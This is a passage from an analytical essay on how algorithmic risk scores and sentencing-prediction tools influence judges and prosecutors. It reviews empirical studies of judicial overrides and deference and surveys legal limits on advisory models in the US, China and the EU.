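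In many counties those reports contained little beyond what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant, and getting one could take 60 days. One judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Others did not know that the tool existed or where to find its output. In Pruss's summary of *Ghosting the Machine*, one judge wonders whether the output was supposed to arrive by email.

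Of the 86 judges Pruss approached, 15 agreed to take part, and they were probably more familiar with such tools than average. If so, judges elsewhere in the state may have used the tool even less. But the study is poor evidence that judges can resist a suggested sentence, because the tool never suggested one. A decision model that displays "18 months" gives judges an anchor even if they think little of the model.

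### When a mistake against advice costs more

Advice can also change a decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. In McLaughlin and Spiess's theoretical model, a recommendation becomes a reference point, and a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if she made it by going against the recommendation. If a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain and he commits a new crime, she is in more trouble than if she had received no recommendation.

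In simple form, the judge releases a defendant when

p × (B + E) ≤ (1 − p) × W

Here p is the chance that the defendant misbehaves if released. B is the judge's usual loss from releasing someone who misbehaves, and W is the loss from detaining someone who would have behaved well. E is the extra loss from a bad release that went against a recommendation to detain, and is zero if there was no such recommendation.

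Suppose B is 3, W is 1 and E is 2, and the judge believes that the defendant has a 20% chance of misbehaving.

| Expected cost to the judge | No recommendation | Recommendation to detain |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Detain | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Cheaper choice | Release | Detain |

The judge still thinks the defendant's risk is 20%, but she now detains him. The recommendation has lowered the highest risk she will accept from 25% to about 17%, so it changes her decision about anyone whose risk she puts between those figures. She still releases someone she considers a 10% risk. The advice therefore matters most in doubtful cases, where a judge's own knowledge of the defendant could have been most useful. Perhaps she would have put this man's risk at 35% if his employer had not come to court to vouch for him. The employer persuaded her to lower her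 estimate, but she now detains him at either figure.

A judge may regret a mistake more if she made it against advice, even without pressure from newspapers or superiors. This could come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, if she compares the result with what would have happened had she followed the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess show that giving extra weight to such mistakes can make decisions worse than they would be with no recommendation.

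They expect advice to detain to influence decisions more than advice to release, because only a bad release is likely to be noticed. Advice to release can still have an effect, as Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results implies. A decision model might work in either direction. If a judge's decision goes wrong, she can use the model's prediction to argue that most of her colleagues would have done the same, or her critics can use it to argue that most would not have.

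McLaughlin and Spiess's model shows that a decision can change even when beliefs do not, but not how often this happens. They did not test the model on judges.

### Having to justify a departure

Some courts place a burden on every judge who departs from the advice, even if the decision turns out well. In China, according to Jiajun Luo's account for the University of Cologne, judges must search for similar cases, which software selects, before they rule. If a draft judgment triggers one of the warnings described earlier, the judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before proceeding.

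In the example above, suppose a mistake brings no extra blame, but having to write a justification for release adds 0.3 to the judge's loss. Her loss from releasing the defendant is now 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.8 from detaining him, so she detains him. If the justification added more than 1, she would detain even someone she was certain would behave well. By contrast, fear of blame for a mistake has no effect on a judge who is certain that she is right.

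The effect of a duty to give reasons depends on who reads them. In Kentucky a two-word reason was enough, but when a Chinese judge gives reasons, they have to satisfy her superiors. One provincial high court told Luo that the change was from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

The court's internal authorities often decide what counts as a similar case, so they can influence a judgment without giving an order. Luo reports that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province, where software drafts whole judgments, called the result "multiple-choice justice".

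Luo's short account omits how many warnings judges receive and how often they change a draft in response. Chinese judges answered to their superiors before the software existed, so some of the conformity would exist without it. But the mechanism applies directly to decision models, because the warnings compare a judge's draft with past decisions, not with a forecast of what the defendant will do.

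### Judges before an election

American judicial elections let researchers see what happens when mistakes have worse consequences for judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations based on a risk score. Just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

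The study's appendix covers 38,953 cases and 55 judges, of whom 17 faced re-election in 2017. The tool recommended detention for 20% of defendants, and over the whole period judges released about two thirds of them anyway. Angelova and colleagues report almost identical averages for judges who did and did not face re-election, so an average over several years would have hidden the change.

This result fits the idea that judges were protecting themselves, because public scrutiny rises in the weeks before a vote and falls afterwards. It is hard to explain the result by judges learning from the risk score, since the score is no more informative before a vote than after it.

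They might have done so without any advice, though. Berdejo and Yuchtman (2012) found that sentence lengths followed judges' election cycles with no algorithm involved, and found no such cycles among judges about to retire. In the worked example, an election that raised the ordinary cost of a bad release from 3 to 5 would lead the judge to detain the defendant even without a recommendation. A nervous judge may jail more of the people who look dangerous, and the tool recommends detention for many of the same people.

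Comparing defendants just above and just below the tool's cut-off would help to separate the two explanations. Suppose judges normally release 80% of those just below it and 70% of those just above. If the figures fall to 75% and 65% before an election, judges have become harsher in general. If only the second figure falls, to 60%, the recommendation has gained influence.

### Telling learning from deference

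A judge may change her decision because advice changed her mind about the case, or because she deferred to it without learning anything that justified doing so. Court records usually look the same either way, so researchers need situations in which the two explanations predict different behavior.

| Why the judge moves towards the advice | Does her view of the case change? | Would she follow a number she knew was random? | Does the advice gain influence when mistakes cost her more? |
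|---|---|---|---|
| She learns from it | Yes | No | No |
| The number anchors her | Perhaps only the number she puts on it | Yes | Probably not |
| She fears blame | No | Probably not, as it would offer little protection | Yes |
| She wants to avoid justifying a departure | No | Yes, if the duty still applied | No |

The most direct test would be to ask the judge for her own estimate of the risk before she sees the recommendation and again after. The second estimate has to come before her decision, because a judge who has already deferred may raise her estimate to justify what she decided. If her estimate rises from 20% to 33% and she detains the defendant, she may have learned something from the recommendation. If it stays at 20% and she detains him anyway, the advice has changed something other than her belief about the risk. The studies in Dane County and Kentucky measured judges' decisions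 but not their risk estimates.

A judge who raises her estimate after seeing a tool's advice has not necessarily learned from it, because the number could have acted as an anchor. Researchers could test for learning by varying the quality of the advice. A judge who is learning should give less weight to a tool when she is told it is inaccurate, and none to a number she knows is random. Courts cannot give judges random recommendations in live cases, but researchers can in hypothetical cases.

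Existing records offer a partial substitute. Virginia's weak risk score lost influence over time, as one would expect if judges were learning. But learning about the defendants cannot explain why Kentucky's judges became more lenient towards those who were obviously low-risk. Those judges did learn what the legislature wanted, though, and a judge who thinks she owes the legislature some respect on such a question may have good reason to defer.

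## When people depart from the advice, do they decide better?

A judge's freedom to override advice has practical value if she has relevant information that the model lacks and uses it well. For example, she might know that a man has just started treatment for the addiction behind his offences, and release him even though the advice, based on his risk score, is to detain him. If such decisions usually turn out worse than following the advice would have, they harm the people she jails needlessly or the victims of those she should not have released.

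Some defences of independence do not depend on accuracy. Tiarks (2021), in *The impact of algorithms on legitimacy in sentencing*, links the authority of the courts to the fairness of their sentencing process. Someone who holds such a view might want a human to decide even if she makes more mistakes than a model. Research on overrides cannot refute that position, but it can help to show how many more mistakes, if any, the human makes.

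The best evidence is about a risk score used in bail decisions. When judges in one American city departed from the score, most did worse than it would have, and a small minority did better.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova and colleagues (Review of Economic Studies, 2025), studies a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to give bail judges a risk score. The detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper. The version of the score studied, in use from 2016 to early 2020, rated each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each on a scale of 1 to 6. Defendants with a 6 for new arrest were recommended for detention. Everyone else was recommended for release, in most cases with regular check-ins.

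The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who could override the tool for any reason. They overrode it in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% where it recommended detention. The recommendation still seems to have influenced them, because release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it switched from release to detention.

It would be unfair to judge overrides simply by counting how many of the released people misbehave, since a lenient judge will have more misconduct than a strict one even if she predicts equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate:

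difference = M(judge) − M(tool at the same release rate)

The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them misbehave, a rate of 15%. If releasing the 80 with the lowest scores from the tool would have given a rate of 13%, the judge's departures from the tool's ranking raised misconduct by two percentage points. If she agreed with the ranking and only wanted to release more people than the tool's designers did, the difference would be zero.

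The 13% has to be estimated because the judge jailed some of the 80 people the tool would have released, and nobody knows how they would have behaved had they been free. This is known as the selective labels problem. But judges worked in rotating shifts, and chance largely determined which judge saw which defendant within a shift, so different judges saw broadly similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 80% of the people with low scores see misconduct by 11% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 13% for the whole group. The researchers repeated this for a range of cut-offs. Without the random assignment, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool.

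With it, they estimate that 90% of the judges did worse and 10% did better. The standard error on the 90% is 6 points, so the share who did better could be close to zero or as high as a fifth. On average, the judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges do not look like luck.

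The better judges also tended to be fairer than the tool, in the sense that white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct had more similar chances of release.

A much less certain estimate is that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. Of the people released, 15.9% misbehaved, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. Since 83% went free, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people in jail would have misbehaved if released, so the judges were jailing the safer defendants. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure is one point higher, the 9% becomes 15%, and the jailed and released groups look about equally risky.

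The results suggest that the tool alone would have predicted better than most judges who had its advice. Because every judge in the study saw that advice, the results do not show whether the judges would have done better or worse without it.

### What the better judges used

To find out what set the better judges apart, the researchers put those who had very probably done worse than the tool in a "low-skill" group and the rest in a "high-skill" group. The high-skill group probably includes some judges who also did worse than the tool.

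Both groups overrode the tool about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used, but they differed over facts it left out. In one sample report, the tool recommended release with in-person check-ins for a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The pretrial officer recommended something harsher, noting a threat to others, signs of mental illness and an existing release on similar charges.

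High-skill judges were more likely to detain people with such aggravating factors or with a charge of violence against an adult, both of which were signs of higher risk. Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, which were only weakly related to risk. In a survey of 28 of the judges about setting money bail, the high-skill group reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

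Low-skill judges also overreacted to shocking cases. In the four shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often. The case provided almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the release rate falling furthest in the second shift after the case, to about 12 points below normal. High-skill judges showed no clear change. Among all the judges, the drop was about 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants, and misconduct among those released hardly changed.

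A court could not easily identify the better judges by their backgrounds. Experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not predict performance. The only significant difference was that former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Some of the gap between the groups may come from money bail. The study counts a defendant as released only if he got out. If a judge sets the same bail for two men, and the riskier one pays while the safer one can't, her results look worse because she is counted as releasing the riskier man and detaining the safer one. Low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for people with the same risk score, and did particularly badly when they set it. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. If those conditions prevent misconduct, the better results partly reflect the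 conditions as well as the choice of whom to release.

### A model of the same judges

Angelova and colleagues also built models that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts the tool used. They then simulated releasing defendants in the order of these predictions. The two groups' models produced almost the same misconduct rates, slightly higher than the tool's.

The low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions. Defendants' misconduct rate was 3.5 points higher under these judges than under the tool, and the judges' habitual use of the recorded facts explained only 0.7 points of that. Most of the gap came from departures from their usual practice. As in judgemental bootstrapping, the model did better because it left out the noise in their decisions.

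The high-skill judges decided better than the model of their decisions because they used facts that the model did not have. If the city had used a decision model as advice, low-skill and high-skill judges would have seen much the same prediction, but following it would have improved the low-skill judges' decisions and made the high-skill judges' decisions worse.

### Mistakes that a judge's preferences cannot explain

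A judge may depart from a risk score because she cares about something besides preventing misconduct, such as keeping young people out of jail, or because she saw something in court that isn't in the data. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2022) looks for decisions that remain mistaken after allowing for such explanations. It tests the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York City bail records from 2008 to 2013. Rambachan's risk model had never advised these judges, so the study is about prediction mistakes in general, not overrides.

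Suppose a judge releases people whenever she thinks their risk of missing court is below some limit, and her beliefs are accurate. Then the people she releases must have a lower average risk than the people she detains, even if she also uses facts that nobody recorded. Now suppose that, among young white defendants, 40% of the high-scoring people she releases miss court, while at most 25% of the low-scoring people she detains would have done so. No single limit, applied with accurate beliefs, can produce both sets of decisions. Rambachan worked out upper bounds like this 25% from the records of more lenient judges who saw similar defendants.

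He let each judge have a different limit for each combination of race and age, and still found such contradictions for at least 20% of the 25 judges. When he let the limit depend on race and the severity of the charge instead, the figure was 32%. These are minimums, because the test can miss a judge's mistakes. The contradictions were greatest for people with very low or very high predicted risk, whom the judges treated too much alike. Kleinberg and colleagues found a related pattern in New York, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

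Rambachan then simulated replacing decisions by the judges who had failed the test with a rule based on predicted risk. Whether replacing all of their decisions helped depended on how bad an unnecessary detention is compared with a missed court date. It was an improvement for most values, but if an unnecessary detention is between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed date, it brought no gain or made things worse. Replacing only the decisions about defendants with the lowest and highest predicted risk was never worse than leaving the judges alone, and was up to 20% better. All of these results use pessimistic assumptions about the defendants whose behaviour nobody observed.

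A likely reason is that the judges knew something useful about defendants in the middle of the range. A judge can therefore be right to depart from a prediction in doubtful cases, even if doing so is a mistake in the cases that look clearest.

### When the score itself is wrong

A study in child welfare is more encouraging about human judgement. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, which predicts whether a child will be reported again or removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

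A technical fault then caused the system to miscalculate some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all cases flagged as needing approval to drop, but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

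Later events supported many of these decisions. Among investigations with displayed scores in the same range, the county opened a case or offered services after more than half of those where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

These workers had advantages that a judge may lack. They had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the score existed. The fault had mostly put zeros where the records showed something else, so a careful worker could see facts that the calculation had missed. The study shows that people can catch errors in a model's data, but not that they can improve on a forecast made from correct data, which most of the bail judges failed to do.

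Judges may also catch some errors and miss others. A study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that when officials in Maryland miscalculated recommended sentences, judges tended to discount those that were too high, but were more likely to go along with those that were too low for violent offences.

### Should most judges simply defer?

Angelova and colleagues' results are a good reason to defer to that tool in that city, at least for predicting misconduct. Judges there were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct when deciding whom to release. The main finding also held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, counted only new crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. In each subgroup of defendants they examined, by race, age, education and severity of charge, at least 74% of the judges did worse than the tool.

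The case is weaker for other courts. Judges in the city usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which typically lasted under five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the defendant appeared by video. Judges in that position have little chance to learn anything the tool leaves out. In Dane County, where lawyers for both sides argued in front of the defendant, the commissioners imposed less unnecessary cash bail than they would have by always following their tool.

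The measure of misconduct can also be unfair to a judge. If people from two neighbourhoods offend equally often, a judge who treats them alike will still seem to release too many people from the more heavily policed one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies of missed court dates more, because these depend less on the police. The mid-Atlantic finding meets that standard, but many risk scores for sentencing predict only new arrests or convictions.

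Sentencing raises a more basic problem because judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "omitted payoff" problem. A judge who imprisons a low-risk fraudster may have predicted his behaviour perfectly but think he deserves prison. Angelova and colleagues say that this makes their method hard to apply to sentencing. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that choosing which outcome to predict and how to measure accuracy is already a moral choice. In Virginia, simulations suggest that strictly following the risk score would have reduced incarceration, but also slightly increased reoffending and led to relatively longer sentences for young offenders. Whether the judges were wrong to depart from it depends on how much each of those results matters.

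Nobody can say an override was wrong without an agreed outcome to judge it by. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, asks how to assess algorithms that recommend sentences. The answer depends on what punishment is for, and people who agree that offenders should get what they deserve may still disagree about whether a burglary deserves one year or three. Chiao would avoid this difficulty by comparing algorithms with real judges instead of an ideal. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that one still needs to know the ideal to tell whether a change is an improvement. That seems right for the length of a sentence, but Chiao's comparison still works for consistency, which a court can measure without knowing the correct sentence.

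If a model predicts that prosecutors would charge a shoplifter and a prosecutor lets her go with a warning, there will be no trial to test the decision. When the model is based on past decisions, an override shows only that the official did something unusual for that kind of case. The override may be a mistake, or it may be a sensible decision where the earlier ones were bad.

### The trouble with "individual circumstances"

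These objections can be used to defend bad decisions as well as good ones. A judge can always say that she departed from the advice because of the individual circumstances of the case. Rambachan shows formally that if every recorded fact about a defendant may affect the judge's aims, then any pattern of decisions is consistent with perfect predictions. Her mistakes can be detected only if somebody specifies which facts may affect her aims and which should matter only as evidence of risk.

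An appeal to the circumstances of a case can also hide bias. The low-skill judges in the mid-Atlantic city had plenty of information that the tool left out, and race was part of what they used. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that an early version of Albright's research found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Virginia's judges also followed such recommendations more often for white defendants. Each decision may have looked reasonable on its own, and the pattern appears only when researchers compare many of them.

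A judge's reason for departing from the advice is easier to test if it is specific. If she releases people against the advice because they have jobs, the court can check how often those people return to court. In sentencing there may be no such outcome to check, but the court can still check whether she gives a job the same weight for Black and white offenders.

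## What does the law require when a model only advises?

Most rules on advisory models require a human to make the final decision, and it is usually easy to check that one did. Courts have a much harder time finding out whether the advice determined the outcome. Some rules try to limit the influence of advice, but they depend mainly on the judge's own account of her reasons or on general patterns of use.

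The leading American judgment is about a risk score. European and Chinese rules are broad enough to cover decision models too, although the main European duties do not apply until December 2027.

### A score may not be the deciding factor

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him high on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecution cited them anyway, and the judge gave the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history as reasons for ruling out probation.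 The judge sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence and set limits for later cases. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to determine whether someone is imprisoned or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

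These limits are hard to apply consistently, because the court also approved using COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Suppose a judge is about to imprison two burglars but diverts one because of his low score. The other then goes to prison partly because his score was higher.

Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to distinguish considering a score from relying on it. In her view, judges may consider a score along with other factors, but a sentence that depends on it would violate due process. Her distinction is close to a causal test, since a sentence depends on a score if the judge would have chosen a different sentence without it.

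The evidence on that point came from the judge himself, who said at a later hearing that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same". The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may have been right, but he was defending his own decision, and people are bad at recognizing this kind of influence on themselves, as the German dice experiment showed.

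A risk score can still decide a sentence even if the judge must give independent reasons. Suppose a judge is torn between probation and two years in prison for a man with a serious offence and a steady job, and a high risk score leads her to choose prison. She can truthfully write that the offence was serious. An appeal court will see a sufficient reason for prison, but not that she would have chosen probation without the score. The court can detect a breach of the rule if a judge gives no reason except the score, or admits that it was decisive. A defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

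If courts applied Wisconsin's limits literally, a predicted sentence would be useless, because it is a prediction of severity alone. But the court imposed the limit because the risk of reoffending has little to do with what an offender deserves or with deterring others. That reason applies less clearly to a decision model, because the past sentences behind it already reflect judges' views on those matters. Federal judges can consult average prison terms in JSIN, under the instructions described earlier.

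The distinction between informing and determining a decision is common in the United States. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2026), the country has no federal framework for AI in court, and risk tools may support a judge's sentencing decision but cannot determine it.

### Do warnings help?

The Wisconsin court also required a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. It must tell the judge that:

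- the company keeps its method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers designed it for the prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

The court expected this to help judges give the score the right weight. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, called that unlikely. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin argued that a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal, regardless of the instructions.

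In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants decided whether to grant bail in 50 real past cases, for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed the participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. The participants also did not get better at identifying the people who reoffended.

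A warning can change a judge's estimate of risk without changing her decision. If she refuses bail whenever she puts the risk above 50%, she will still refuse it after a warning lowers her estimate from 70% to 60%.

The researchers then tried stronger versions of the warnings. Plain language made no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were. The warnings also had no effect on bail decisions when participants saw the prediction before deciding anything themselves. Only a combination of feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings clearly made people follow the advice less. But they became less likely to follow it when it was closer to the truth, so they got worse at telling good advice from bad.

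The experiment's participants were not judges, and they made bail decisions, whereas the Wisconsin warnings are for sentencing. A judge who sees the same warning every week might learn to use it or stop reading it. Still, the experiment gives courts little reason to treat a printed warning as evidence that a judge gave a score the right weight.

Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result in Loomis's case, would have gone beyond a warning and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would give an appeal court something to review, but her own court had struggled to assess the tool. She wrote that at the hearing the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to accept a brief from the company that makes COMPAS.

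### Assistance only

China's Supreme People's Court reserves the power to decide for judges in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of AI in Judicial Fields*, issued in December 2022. AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output may serve only as a reference, users may decline its help or stop using it at any time, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. The document is guidance for courts, and according to the Blavatnik School of Government, China had no nationwide regulation specifically on AI in criminal proceedings as of August 2025.

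A court would breach this rule if it let software issue a judgment by itself, and anyone who knew the procedure could detect that. But a judge who copies the predicted sentence into every judgment still formally has the final say. The opinion promotes AI as well as limiting it. It called for all courts to be using AI tools by the end of 2025, which may make it harder for judges to exercise their right to decline them. It also allows supervising judges to use the output as a reference.

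The High People's Court of Jiangsu province has a platform that compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the system predicts 20 months and the judge drafts a sentence of 26. If the system measures the gap as a share of the prediction, the gap is 30%, and a 25% threshold would trigger a warning. The judge may then lower the sentence to 24 months, and the published judgment will look like her unaided decision.

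If the court kept the judge's draft sentence, the model's warning and the final sentence, it would have unusually good evidence of what the advice changed. The draft would be imperfect evidence, since a judge who expects warnings may choose a safe sentence from the start. An appeal court that sees only the final judgment has much less evidence of the advice's effect.

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) also leave decisions to human judges and include human oversight among their principles. They are not binding, and a court that adopted them would still have to decide what counts as evidence of real oversight.

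### When a score counts as a decision

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered more than who formally makes a decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

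The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as where national law authorises the decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know the method.

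The judgment does not apply directly to criminal courts, because the GDPR excludes processing by authorities for the purpose of prosecuting crimes or carrying out penalties. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers that processing, and countries implement it through their own laws. The directive's Article 11 contains a similar ban on decisions based solely on automated processing, if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him. National law may authorise such decisions, but must at least give the person a right to human intervention.

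The directive's wording is close enough to the GDPR's for a court to extend the SCHUFA reasoning to a sentencing tool, especially one that a company or ministry runs and a judge merely consults. But part of the reasoning does not carry over. When the Court described the gap in protection, it relied on the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision, which the directive's right of access does not include. A government could also argue that a judge does much more than pass on a score, because she normally hears argument and gives reasons.

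The available evidence suggests that most tools would not meet the standard even if it applied. Judges rejected about half of the recommendations to detain in the mid-Atlantic city and about half of the recommendations for leniency in Kentucky, so they were far from following the advice in "almost all" cases. The advice still changed some of those decisions, so a test based on the general pattern can miss cases in which the advice was decisive.

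A court could also mistake agreement with a decision model for reliance on it, because judges would often reach the predicted decision without seeing the prediction. To apply the SCHUFA test properly, the court would need to know how often judges' decisions matched the model's predictions before they had access to it.

### Oversight as a duty of design

The EU's AI Act can regulate a system that only advises. Its high-risk category includes tools that assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to a case (European Union, 2024), which covers a model that suggests a sentence to a judge. A recital, which explains the Act but does not create a separate duty, adds that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's draft guidelines confirm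 that human involvement does not change a system's classification. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, points out that the guidelines exclude tools used by lawyers, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. A defence lawyer could therefore bring to court a sentence predicted by software outside this category.

Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A developer might try to meet the awareness requirement with training or a warning on the screen, but Engel and Grgić-Hlača's results suggest that such warnings may not change decisions.

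The Act would provide more evidence than the Wisconsin rule. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and a person significantly affected by a decision based on a system's output can ask for an explanation of the role the system played. In a sentencing case, the log could prove that the judge opened the recommendation before writing the judgment. But it would not record what she would have decided without the recommendation, and the explanation of the system's role would be her own account.

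An exemption covers some systems that detect decision-making patterns or departures from earlier ones. The system must not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. It also must not pose a significant risk of harm, for example by materially influencing the outcome. A system used to audit closed cases could qualify. A system that warns judges about their draft judgments is less likely to qualify, because its purpose is to make them reconsider. The developer assesses whether the exemption applies before putting the system on the market, when there may be no evidence of how judges respond to it.

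A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour or performance at work. A sentencing model that uses a defendant's job, age and record may well do this. A system that tracks how far a named judge departs from past practice arguably profiles the judge. However, the Act's example of a tool that could avoid high-risk status is one that checks whether a teacher has departed from an earlier grading pattern, so tracking a judge in a similar way may not count as profiling.

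None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards that developers are supposed to follow, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

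Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban concerns risk scores, but a model that predicts only a judge's decision does not make that kind of prediction.

### Are prosecutors judicial authorities?

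The AI Act counts public bodies responsible for prosecuting crimes as law enforcement authorities, so prosecutors' tools are high-risk if they appear on the Act's law enforcement list. The list covers systems that assess the reliability of evidence, the risk of reoffending, or people's traits and past criminal behaviour, as well as systems used for profiling in the course of a prosecution.

A charging model could fall outside that list. Suppose it uses only the offence, the number of witnesses and the type of evidence to predict whether prosecutors would file charges. It does not forecast reoffending, and it might not profile the suspect or assess whether evidence is reliable. It would then be high-risk only if the prosecutor counted as a judicial authority, a term the Act does not define.

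In France and Italy, prosecutors belong to the same profession as judges. In cases about European arrest warrants, the Court of Justice has accepted French prosecutors as judicial authorities but rejected German ones, because the executive could give them instructions in individual cases. The same distinction may not apply to the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and state that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

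*Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026) sets out guidelines for the Americas that deal directly with charging. It was written for the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, a regional body, and draws partly on UNESCO's guidelines for courts. The guidelines are recommendations, and would let AI support prosecutors but never replace them in decisions that the law assigns to them, such as charging or negotiating an alternative to trial. Tools that guide the choice between prosecution and dismissal would count as high-risk, as would tools that prioritise cases, such as the Zacatecas model.

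Pizarro Zúñiga doubts that nominal human oversight protects anyone. Prosecutors in the region often have too many cases to review a tool's output properly, and in practice support staff make many decisions that the law reserves for prosecutors. A defendant might be able to challenge a decision in court if he could prove that no prosecutor had really intervened in it.

The guidelines would help by requiring a record of the input data, the model's version and output, the human review and the final decision. Suppose one prosecutor reads a file for an hour and agrees with the tool, while another approves its recommendation after ten seconds. Their reviews would look the same if both were recorded only as "reviewed and approved". If the record included times, a court could at least ask how the second prosecutor had reviewed the evidence. But even an hour's reading would not show that the first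 prosecutor would have charged the suspect without the recommendation.

### France's ban on profiling judges

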